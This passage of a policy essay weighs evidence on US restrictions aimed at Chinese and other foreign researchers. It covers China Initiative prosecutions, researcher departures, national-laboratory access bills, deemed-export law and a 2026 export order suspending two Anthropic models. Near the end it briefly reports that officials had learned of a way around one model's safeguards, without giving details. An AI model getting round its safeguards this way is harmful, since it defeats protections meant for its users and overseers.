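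The groups are also small. By his coding, at most 53 defendants were Chinese Americans, so the 31 percent who may have been innocent comes to about 16 people. He also excluded 17 people who were abroad when prosecutors charged them, 16 of whom were of Chinese descent. If those 16 people charged abroad were all guilty, including them would lower the share of defendants with Chinese names who may have been innocent from 25 to about 21 percent, still nearly twice the rate for Western names.

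The gap in sentences is harder to interpret. Kim could not control for the value of what each person stole. Four-fifths of those who faced the more serious espionage charge were of Chinese descent, so some of the gap reflects the heavier penalties the law sets for that charge.

He found that only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled. That defendant was a Chinese citizen, but 25 other Chinese citizens stayed. He concludes that fears of flight have little basis. That is fair for the people who got bail, but judges had presumably kept the defendants most likely to flee in jail, so the figures don't show what those defendants would have done.

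Kim's sample also provides very little evidence about the Initiative itself. It leaves out Chen and Hu, whom prosecutors never charged under the Act, and only 52 of the defendants are from the Trump years. Lam cites the study as evidence that pressure from the Initiative was producing more failed prosecutions. Kim did find somewhat higher rates of possible innocence under Trump, but he says the differences were generally not statistically significant. Most of the gap in his data predates the Initiative.

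### A test for prejudice

A gap in charges between groups can arise without prejudice. If people of Chinese descent stole more secrets, fair prosecutors would charge more of them. The economists Fang and Li point out that an earlier version of Kim's study did not try to separate prejudice from a difference in theft rates. They used a method called the outcome test to do so.

Suppose a prosecutor charges anyone whose chance of conviction looks better than 80 percent. If she applies that threshold to everyone, the weakest cases in each group should fail about equally often, however many people she charges from each. If she is prejudiced and will charge a Chinese suspect at 60 percent, more of her cases against Chinese suspects will fail. A higher failure rate for one group therefore suggests that she used a lower threshold for that group.

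Fang and Li gathered 253 cases under the Act from 1996 to June 2021, with 384 individual and 35 corporate defendants. Courts and juries cleared defendants with Chinese names more often and found them guilty on fewer counts, although they faced harsher indictments on average. The result held when Fang and Li looked only at arguably borderline cases, and when they left out cases found through press releases, which might over-represent China. When prosecutors announced that someone had stolen from a listed company, its share price moved much less if the defendant was of Chinese descent, which suggests investors thought the loss less serious.

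This is better evidence of unequal treatment than Kim's, but it depends on Chinese cases being as easy to predict as others. They may not be, because evidence and witnesses in China are out of reach, and a prosecutor who alleges a benefit to the Chinese state has to prove an extra element. The partial acquittal of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, shows how that extra element can affect the numbers. A prosecutor who was over-optimistic but not prejudiced would produce the same pattern. Fang and Li also acknowledge that officials may hurry to charge a foreign citizen who might leave the country. They appropriately conclude only that prejudice "may have" tainted the department's decisions.

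### The department's defence

Olsen ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022, after a three-month review. In his speech, he said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under the Initiative's name had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He conceded only that perception in the speech, although Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Ends Trump-Era China Initiative* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports that he found the focus on China raised unacceptable civil-rights concerns. When questioned afterwards, he said he had found no indication of bias, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022).

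Defenders of the programme often give that answer too much weight. Olsen described the review as "forward-looking" and said its key question was whether the framework still suited the department's needs. He did not describe any comparison of how prosecutors had treated similar suspects of different descent, which would be needed to detect bias. The department was also judging itself. Its review does not refute Fang and Li, and doesn't seem to have been designed to.

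A stronger defence is that China itself selects people by descent. The FBI's Boston office said that China uses some Chinese students in the United States to collect technology. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese officer who pursued aviation engineers, had an agent gather reports on people born in China or Taiwan. Investigators who follow officers like Xu will spend much of their time on people of Chinese descent, even if the investigators are not prejudiced.

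This justifies interest in the people such an officer contacts, but not suspicion of everyone who resembles them. If a country had 100,000 researchers of Chinese descent, and China had recruited 90 of them and 10 other researchers, nine in ten recruits would be of Chinese descent, but 99,910 of the 100,000 would not have been recruited. Olsen himself described Chinese communities in America as people whom the Chinese government "targets as victims", and he worried that lost trust would keep them from reporting crimes.

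If ethnic profiling means choosing suspects for their ancestry, the statistics make it plausible but don't prove it, and Lieber's conviction shows that investigators also pursued at least one prominent scientist with no Chinese ancestry. There is much better evidence that the academic part of the programme treated ordinary contact with China as a warning sign. A professor who grew up in Wuhan is far more likely than a colleague from Ohio to have co-authors in China, so this test falls mainly on people of Chinese descent even if investigators ignore ancestry. The critics are right about that part of the programme, but they have a weaker case against the trade-secret prosecutions, many of which rested on files that someone had demonstrably taken.

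### Attempts to bring it back

The department could still prosecute researchers after Olsen replaced the China Initiative. Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022) describes the replacement as a broader strategy against hostile states, and Olsen named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China. His division would now supervise grant cases closely and weigh whether the person had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether it involved national or economic security. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges.

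Republicans objected to the decision. Senator Charles Grassley expressed "deep concern" in a Judiciary Committee letter to Olsen five days later (Grassley 2022). The House passed a bill in September 2024 to restore the programme, but the Senate did not take it up.

The next attempt to revive the China Initiative came in September 2025, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report told the Justice Department to restore the programme's policies (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). The department would have had to set up an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence (NextShark, *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*). Chu, a House Democrat, and Hirono, a Senate Democrat, wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committees to oppose the instruction. More than 1,000 academics and over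 80 organisations also objected, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). The version the House passed on 8 January 2026 left the instruction out. Chen, by then one of the best-known opponents of a revival, said that the old programme had "misdirected and ruined lives".

Some lawyers think the China Initiative has returned without the name. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, told an online panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Some of his clients had their homes searched, and border officers stopped others. Most of the investigations had not led to charges.

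Fisher sees these cases because researchers in trouble hire him, so his caseload may have grown faster than the national total. The panel's host, the Asian American Scholar Forum, had also campaigned against reviving the Initiative. Still, a defence lawyer is among the first people outside government to notice such a change, and there is no official count to compare with his impression. Outsiders could examine the original Initiative because it had a name and its cases left court records. If agents search a professor's house in 2026 and no charge follows, there may be no public record to count.

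## What does it cost to lose or exclude these researchers?

When agents search a professor's house, colleagues hear about it even if no charge follows. One may take a job abroad, another may drop a joint project, and a student in Beijing may decide to apply elsewhere. Suspicion and outright bans can therefore drive researchers away, keep others from coming, and make those who stay less productive. The best studies of departures and lost productivity date from the China Initiative and mostly cover university science. The evidence on people who never come is mainly from AI.

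### Fear and departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, nearly all of them professors, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, 65 percent worried about working with colleagues in China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had ever won a federal grant, 45 percent had considered not applying for more. The paper also says that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, but this figure combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure.

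The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, and nobody knows how many ignored it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this self-selection would exaggerate the harm, as would respondents' knowledge of the survey's purpose.

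A broader University of Arizona survey in 2021 went to scientists with Chinese names at 83 universities and to a comparison group. About 42 percent of the Chinese respondents said the China Initiative or FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay. Only 6.8 percent of the people contacted replied, so this survey may have the same bias.

People were also afraid for reasons other than the Initiative. When asked why they felt unsafe, respondents to the Xie survey cited anti-Asian hate and violence (65 percent) almost as often as government investigations (67 percent).

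Leaving is much harder than thinking about it. To count departures, Xie and colleagues searched publication records for scientists with Chinese surnames who had published their first paper while at an American institution and later moved to a Chinese one.

| Year | Engineering and computer science | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 370 |
| 2014 | 138 | 691 |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 |
| 2019 | 202 | 1,173 |
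| 2020 | 244 | 1,215 |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 |

They conclude that the trend picked up speed after 2018, which is true in absolute numbers but not in percentage terms. The total grew by about 14 percent a year between 2010 and 2018 and by about 12 percent a year afterwards. Annual growth rose from 12 to 15 percent in engineering and computer science and from 14 to 15 percent in mathematics and physical science, but fell from 15 to 7 percent in the life sciences. Nearly two-thirds of the overall increase since 2018 came in 2021, when the pandemic was also disrupting people's plans.

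The count has no denominator either. It includes doctoral students who publish a paper in America and then go home, so it would rise as more Chinese students came, even if each was no more likely to leave. It also lacks a comparison group, such as Indian scientists, who lived through the same pandemic without a programme aimed at their country. The Initiative may well have pushed some people out, but these numbers can't show how many, because salaries and laboratories in China were improving at the same time.

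The losses were also small compared with the number of people arriving. American universities awarded 5,730 science and engineering doctorates to Chinese students on temporary visas in 2020, and about 87 percent of such graduates have traditionally stayed, so the United States was probably still gaining more Chinese scientists than it lost.

Some of those who left were hard to replace. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, now runs Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Xie and colleagues, a widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu back.

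### Scientists who stayed but did less

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked American universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known inquiries covered 214 scientists, about 90 percent of them over links to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to the much larger group of life scientists who had reason to worry.

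Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 senior researchers who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. They checked how the gap changed after 2018. The researchers with co-authors in China published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison, and their papers drew about 10 percent fewer citations. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

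The pandemic is the main rival explanation. It affected everyone, but China's long border closure presumably did more harm to people who worked with China. Jia and colleagues answer that the decline had begun by 2019, which weakens this explanation, although papers from 2019 collected many of their citations during the pandemic. They also found larger declines in fields that relied more on NIH money, a pattern that a border closure would not obviously cause. Better offers in China explain little of the result, because few of these scientists moved and accounting for those who did made no real difference.

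The study is therefore stronger evidence of cause and effect than the departure counts. It still cannot separate the effects of the NIH inquiries from those of the China Initiative, since both began in 2018 and frightened the same people.

The decline was about as large at universities with no publicly reported investigation as at the others. Citations of NIH-funded work fell nearly twice as much for scientists with Asian surnames as for others, but across all their papers the two groups' losses were similar. Interviews with 12 scientists for the study suggest why the harm spread beyond the people investigated. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them nearly had to close the lab. Others had never faced an inquiry but no longer started projects with China, so they lost access to students, equipment and ideas.

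Small losses per person add up across a group this size. The lowest of the study's main estimates is a loss of about 8 percent of all citations. That equals the output of some 2,800 average members of the group, or 13 times the number of scientists known to have faced an inquiry.

The 10 percent figure doesn't carry over to engineers at frontier labs, who don't apply for NIH grants and rarely write papers with Chinese universities. Their work slows when they aren't allowed to work on the model. According to Just Security, an employer may need a licence for each foreign person whose job involves export-controlled technology, and must keep that person off the controlled work while the application is pending. If a training run fails while the engineer who wrote the code is waiting for a licence, a colleague who knows the code less well has to fix it. No lab appears to have published how much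 work it loses this way, even after Anthropic's foreign staff were locked out of two models for more than two weeks in June 2026.

### Where Chinese AI researchers work now

Established researchers have mostly stayed in America. Of the 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019, ten had moved to China by 2025. With a sample this small, the true share who moved could be from about 5 to 18 percent.

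The ten were unusually accomplished. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Investors valued the company at $35 billion in the summer of 2026, according to *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Bloomberg report. Yang's case shows that a country can lose the founder of a serious competitor even if it keeps nearly 90 percent of its researchers.

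Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers had all reached America by 2019, so they cannot show how many younger people decided not to come. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, is more useful for that. In it, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang trace the careers of more than 10,000 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025 (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent (The Information, *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*).

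American policy explains at most part of this. Chinese universities now supply more of the field, with 57 percent of the researchers holding a Chinese first degree, up from 46 percent in 2022. More of those graduates also work in China. Ma put the share at 69 percent, up from 57 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of his article for The Washington Post. If that share had not changed, the larger supply alone would have raised China's share of all the researchers by about six points, roughly half of the actual rise. The rest comes from more people choosing to stay or return. The study points to both jobs in China's AI industry and tighter US visa rules as reasons, but nobody has separated their effects.

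These are also shares of a growing total. NeurIPS accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of top researchers in America may have risen even though America's share fell. American institutions have also not clearly become less dependent on China. Stan reports that the proportion of their researchers with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points, although The Economist's count for the same conference showed a slight fall.

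Reports of a mass return to China are based on thinner data. 凤凰网 reports that China's education ministry counted 570,600 students leaving to study abroad in 2025 and 535,600 coming back, but these figures cover all subjects and destinations and include students on one-year master's degrees. The same report lists attractions for returning founders, such as grants of up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) in Shenzhen. One researcher who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined the Chinese AI company Zhipu said he had gone home for his wife. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) names notable people from many fields, but a list of ten can't show whether departures are becoming more common.

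China has had much less success recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). An Iranian or Russian engineer rejected by an American lab would therefore be less likely than a Chinese engineer to join a Chinese lab.

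The staff of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models startled American competitors in early 2025, show how far China can get without American training. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart looked up everyone credited on the company's first five papers. In June 2026 they extended the work to 356 authors for the Hoover Institution. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States at some point, and most of them were in China by the time of the update. In the earlier study, 63 percent of the people with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

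Johnston and Zegart conclude that America has trouble retaining the researchers it trains. Their sample can't establish that, since anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to live in China. Someone who looked only at Google's staff would find that nearly everyone from China had stayed in America. Their finding about the 145 is more secure, and it means excluding Chinese citizens from American labs would not stop China from building strong models.

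### Know-how that leaves with the person

Opponents of exclusion argue that it can cause the transfer of knowledge it is meant to prevent. An engineer who loses her job because of her nationality takes what she knows with her, and she has a grievance and needs work. Just Security predicts that barring foreign staff would push the best researchers toward foreign competitors.

The classic example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military during the Second World War. Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary, called the government's treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, and the government withdrew his security clearance, but nobody ever charged him with spying. When he tried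 to leave for China, officials detained him and then kept him under watch for five years, partly because they hoped his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during talks over Americans held in China, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

Qian's application for citizenship is good evidence that he would have stayed if the government had left him alone. It is harder to say how much China gained from his return, because it also had Soviet help, and its first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. His case is also only a limited guide to AI, because China had hardly anyone with his experience in 1955 but now trains more top AI researchers than any other country. An engineer who went home today would add little general expertise, but she might know which of her lab's experiments failed last month, and that could save a rival a great deal of money.

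Such knowledge goes stale quickly in AI, so a few months of paid leave between jobs might be enough to make it outdated, if the employee agrees to the leave. Qian's captors lacked this option and hoped that holding him for five years would have the same effect. In California, where most frontier labs are based, employers generally cannot enforce a contract that bars someone from joining a competitor.

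The most discussed recent departure is Yao Shunyu's. A physicist, he joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in September 2025. In his blog post *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), he attributes about 40 percent of his decision to what he calls Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly its description of China as an "adversarial nation" in a public announcement. He thought most people at the company would disagree with the phrase, but felt he could not stay. He says the other 60 percent involved internal matters he could not discuss.

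Yao left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, though people sometimes cite him as an AI researcher whom American hostility drove back to China. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) still listed him at DeepMind in June 2026 and distinguished him from a namesake at the Chinese company Tencent. Anthropic had not excluded him from anything, and offensive wording was less than half of his stated reason for leaving.

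Yao's case does show how researchers carry know-how between labs. He had worked on Claude from version 3.7 to 4.5, and ten days after resigning he was at a direct competitor. He wrote that he did not want his knowledge to be biased by one lab, especially since labs no longer publish their core research. Anthropic lost a researcher to a rival, but the United States lost nothing. If he had gone to a Chinese lab, the US government would have counted the move as both a loss at home and a gain for China.

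### Lost researchers against stolen weights

One reply from supporters of restrictions is that most researchers stay anyway. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called America's success in keeping them "honestly quite surprising". But the researchers he counted had kept their jobs through suspicion and visa delays, so their decision to stay is a poor guide to what they would do if a rule took away their work.

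The other reply is that a single theft of model weights could do more damage than years of lost output. This may be true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the lost output is nearly certain and the theft may never happen. A restriction pays off only if

*p × L > C + K*

where *p* is the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of a theft, *L* is the damage from one theft, *C* is the yearly cost of lost and slowed work, and *K* is the yearly damage from know-how that the restriction drives to rivals.

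Suppose a lab has 200 employees from states with cooperation-duty laws and would lose 40 of them under a ban. If each of the 40 is worth $5 million a year more than their replacement, *C* is $200 million a year. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $10 billion. Ignoring *K*, the ban breaks even if those 200 people would have caused one theft every 50 years. If they would have caused only one a century, the lab would give up $20 billion of work to avoid a $10 billion loss. If they would have caused one every 20 years, the ban would prevent an average of $500 million a year in losses, which is more than the $200 million it costs.

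All of these figures are invented, and the real ones are mostly missing.

| Number needed | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers whom a ban would drive away or deter | Ten of 100 left for China in six years without a ban | How people respond to an actual ban |
| Value of each one to the lab | Pay, as a rough guide | Output compared with a replacement's |
| Know-how that reaches a rival | Careers of returnees such as Yang | How long a lab's methods stay valuable |
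| Thefts that the ban would prevent | Public insider cases | Insiders nobody caught, and how many thieves the ban would miss |
| Damage from one theft | The cost of training the model | How far ahead it would put the thief, and for how long |

The number of thefts the ban would prevent is the most uncertain figure. At Nowrasteh's rate for foreign-born spies, the 200 people in the example would produce a spying case about every 11 years if they were a thousand times more likely to spy than other immigrants, and every 1,100 years if they were only ten times more likely. The ban is sensible at the higher rate but makes no sense at the lower one. Most such cases would also be much less serious than a theft of weights.

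The damage is uncertain too. Weights lose commercial value as newer models appear, and 凤凰网 describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as one of the strongest Chinese challengers to American models. A stolen model might therefore save China only the time its own labs would need to catch up. The damage would be greater, and hard to measure in dollars, if the stolen model had dangerous abilities that no Chinese model yet had, such as helping with biological weapons.

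Supporters of a ban need *p* and *L* to be large, but they can also strengthen their case by reducing *C*, which depends heavily on what the rule forbids. If the lab kept all 200 people on its research and only stopped them from copying the weights, it would lose far less work and still prevent much of the theft that worries people most. If the same limit applied to every employee, it would also cover the thieves whom a nationality rule misses, though it wouldn't stop an engineer from sharing methods she remembers.

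## What restrictions by nationality have been proposed or tried?

A lab that only stops people from copying the weights still lets a foreign engineer learn how the model works. Supporters of exclusion want to keep her away from the work altogether. The best argument for excluding her does not depend on suspecting her of anything.

### The argument for exclusion

Security investigators mostly examine the person herself, checking for debts, hidden contacts or sympathy for another government. Suppose an engineer passes every such test because she is honest and likes her life in California. Police in her home state could still threaten her brother, and neither her employer nor the FBI could protect him. Evidence of her loyalty does not remove this danger, because it comes from what her home state can do.

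Citizenship is an imperfect measure of that danger, but an employer can check it quickly, whereas an engineer can play down her family ties. A lab cannot take back weights once a thief has copied them, so stopping one theft may justify excluding many harmless people. Exclusion might also protect some of those people, because an officer gains little by threatening the parents of an engineer who has no access to anything valuable.

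These are serious points, but they support limiting access for anyone whose relatives a hostile state can reach, rather than the restriction by nationality that usually follows. Such a rule would cover Mei, the naturalised American with parents in Shanghai, but not Jun, as long as his whole family lives in Vancouver. A passport rule substitutes nationality, which is easier to look up, for the leverage its supporters fear. It could still be worth having if nationality tracks leverage closely enough and the mistakes do little harm, but the fact that loyal people can be coerced doesn't show that either condition holds.

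One can accept that compulsion laws create a risk and still oppose a ban by nationality. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, Kaushik told the Senate energy committee in 2024 that China's intelligence law may oblige "even well-intentioned Chinese researchers" to share information, whatever they have promised an American institution. He also said research security must not target people for their ethnicity, and that the United States should keep attracting the world's best scientists. He asked for better enforcement of existing rules and more education about the risks.

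### Chinese scientists at the national laboratories

The campaign for a ban is most advanced at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to basic physics. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the laboratories' expertise to speed up American AI. Two months later Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to deny Chinese nationals access to any laboratory site, information or technology.

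In their letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026), the senators say that the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal 2024, not counting green card holders. They argue that vetting is not enough because the department's counterintelligence office cannot keep up with the numbers, China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and the regime can compel scientists who have no such links.

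More staff could fix the backlog, and better research would uncover some of the hidden links. Only the point about compulsion would still apply if vetting for loyalty were perfect, and the senators give no example of compulsion. In the next paragraph, they go from saying that scientists "can be compelled" to saying that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". Nothing in the letter supports this much stronger claim.

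*Containment Breach*, from the House Select Committee on China, counts nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals working at the laboratories in 2025. It also describes scientists who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and then returned to China, a group Chinese media called the "Los Alamos Club". One review identified more than 160 of them. Some worked on hypersonic weapons and quieter submarines, and 59 had joined the Thousand Talents programme or its youth branch.

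This is a real drawback of openness, and supporters of exclusion can argue, without relying on compulsion, that a scientist who was never at Los Alamos cannot take its know-how home. But the committee's account of why these scientists went back lists money, patriotism and better careers, not threats. The opening statement at a 2025 US Senate hearing on the laboratories also focused on recruitment through Thousand Talents. Politicians tend to cite compulsion as the reason for a ban, but the evidence they give is of inducement.

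Most of the House report concerns joint research. The committee found about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutions. About half involved institutions that it considers part of China's defence research base. Barring Chinese citizens from the laboratories would not stop an American professor from writing such papers. The SAFE Research Act, a bill attached to the report, would instead deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a security risk.

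The report also includes the opposing argument from several Energy Department executives, who told the committee that Chinese scientists should see how advanced the laboratories are because they would then go home and persuade their colleagues to give up competing. The committee calls this "stunningly naïve", which seems right, since a visitor who sees a better method can also copy it.

Other defenders argue that restrictions would weaken the laboratories' science and make it harder to attract the best people, and that research that is neither classified nor controlled should stay open. The committee replies that the world has plenty of qualified scientists with no links to foreign militaries or intelligence services. This argument is less reassuring in AI, where a large share of the leading researchers took their first degree in China. It also doesn't support restrictions by nationality,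 because most Chinese scientists have no such links.

The senators have not obtained the ban they wanted. In a second letter, which the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) published in June, Cotton and Lee complained that the department had not substantially reduced the exposure. They cited about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 formal employees. The visits and assignments add up to 3,200, the same as the previous year's approvals, but it is unclear from the letters whether the two figures measure the same thing. The senators also asked how the department accounts for the National Intelligence Law. They said the law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate on demand wherever they live, which is the broadest reading of Article 7.

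Since April 2025, a defence law passed by Congress has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the Energy Department grants a waiver. The GATE Act, which Senators Cotton and Lee introduced in March 2025, would go further. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it in June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). A House version followed in August and, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), would bar Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals from all 17 national laboratories. Neither chamber appears to have passed the legislation.

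The list of five countries would not cover some known insider cases. Cuba's best-known agent inside the US government, the defence analyst Ana Montes, was an American citizen by birth. Saudi Arabia, whose officials ran insiders at Twitter, is not on the list.

### How the deemed-export rule works

The US government owns the national laboratories and can decide whom to admit. For private companies, the main restriction on foreign staff comes from export law. Under the deemed-export rule, explaining a technology to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco can count as exporting it to China.

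The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An employer who wants to know whether an engineer needs a licence has to work through five questions:

1. Do the export regulations control this technology or source code? They generally exempt material that is already public.
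2. Would her work release it to her? The Commerce Department, which runs the system, said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release. Nor is access that she could use but hasn't.
3. Is she a foreign person? Citizens, permanent residents, and protected refugees and asylees are not.
4. Which country counts as the destination? The rule looks only at her most recent citizenship or permanent residency.
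5. Would the company need a licence to send the technology to that country? If so, it needs one to show her, unless an exception applies.

Just Security notes that existing exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under separate rules for technical data about weapons, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Since a lab can't always predict what a model will produce, Just Security suggests keeping employees who are Chinese nationals out of some tests that try to draw weapons information from the model, while letting them use it for other work.

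The fourth question can produce odd results. If Jun became a Canadian citizen, the rule would treat him as Canadian, even if the grandmother who raised him still lived in Hefei. The third question matters more for AI labs. Alfozan, the Saudi engineer at OpenAI, reportedly had a green card, so the company would not have needed a deemed-export licence to show him its most secret work. The rule presumably treats permanent residents like citizens because they are expected to stay. That expectation may be fair, but it is little help in judging whether a foreign state can tempt or threaten them.

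Before June 2026, the rule seldom applied to model weights. The Biden administration had planned to add them to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that regulation in May 2025. Because no entry on the list specifically covered weights, a Chinese citizen could generally work on them without a licence. A lab still needed licences for some related technology and for weapons information that a model might generate.

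### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by privately sending it an "is informed" letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of such controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, anywhere in the world or releasing them to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg (2026), which reported from the text. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* says the letter included a threat of criminal charges. *Ceasefire, Not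 Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Because the company could not tell which of its users were foreign, it switched off both models for everyone. The foreign employees lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped to build. The government's letter used the term "foreign person", which does not include green-card holders, so its wording would have let Anthropic keep its permanent residents at work even though they are foreign nationals.

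The government and the press gave several reasons for the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic said it had received no specifics, but understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House about such a method the same day. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) instead mentioned suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5.

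These accounts could all be true, and none of them involves a foreign employee doing anything wrong. The staff seem to have lost access because export law already defines a category, the foreign person, and the letter covered everyone in it.

### Objections to the order, and how it ended

Anthropic said the method it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The company had a commercial interest in saying so. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar case in an open letter two days after the order. They argued that the models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws, and that defenders needed them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions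 on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

Allied governments objected to being treated like adversaries. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, according to a New York Post story that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. His complaint had some legal basis. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order also covered all other foreign nationals. A concern about Chinese military intelligence makes it hard to explain why a British engineer in San Francisco had to stop work.

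The essay also gives reasons to doubt that using a model through the internet counts as a release of technology, since users see only the model's answers and not its weights or source code. The government might reply that someone with enough answers can copy the model through distillation. But a determined programmer can also reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still does not cover the finished program. Giving employees direct access to the weights, however, probably is a release. The order's legal basis was therefore weakest for the public and stronger for the engineers inside Anthropic, even though nobody had accused the engineers of anything.

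A legal-technology company sued over the order on 23 June. No court appears to have ruled on the merits before the government withdrew the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter as also exempting Anthropic's own foreign staff, while Fable 5 stayed under control. Lutnick cited progress in daily talks and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful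 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

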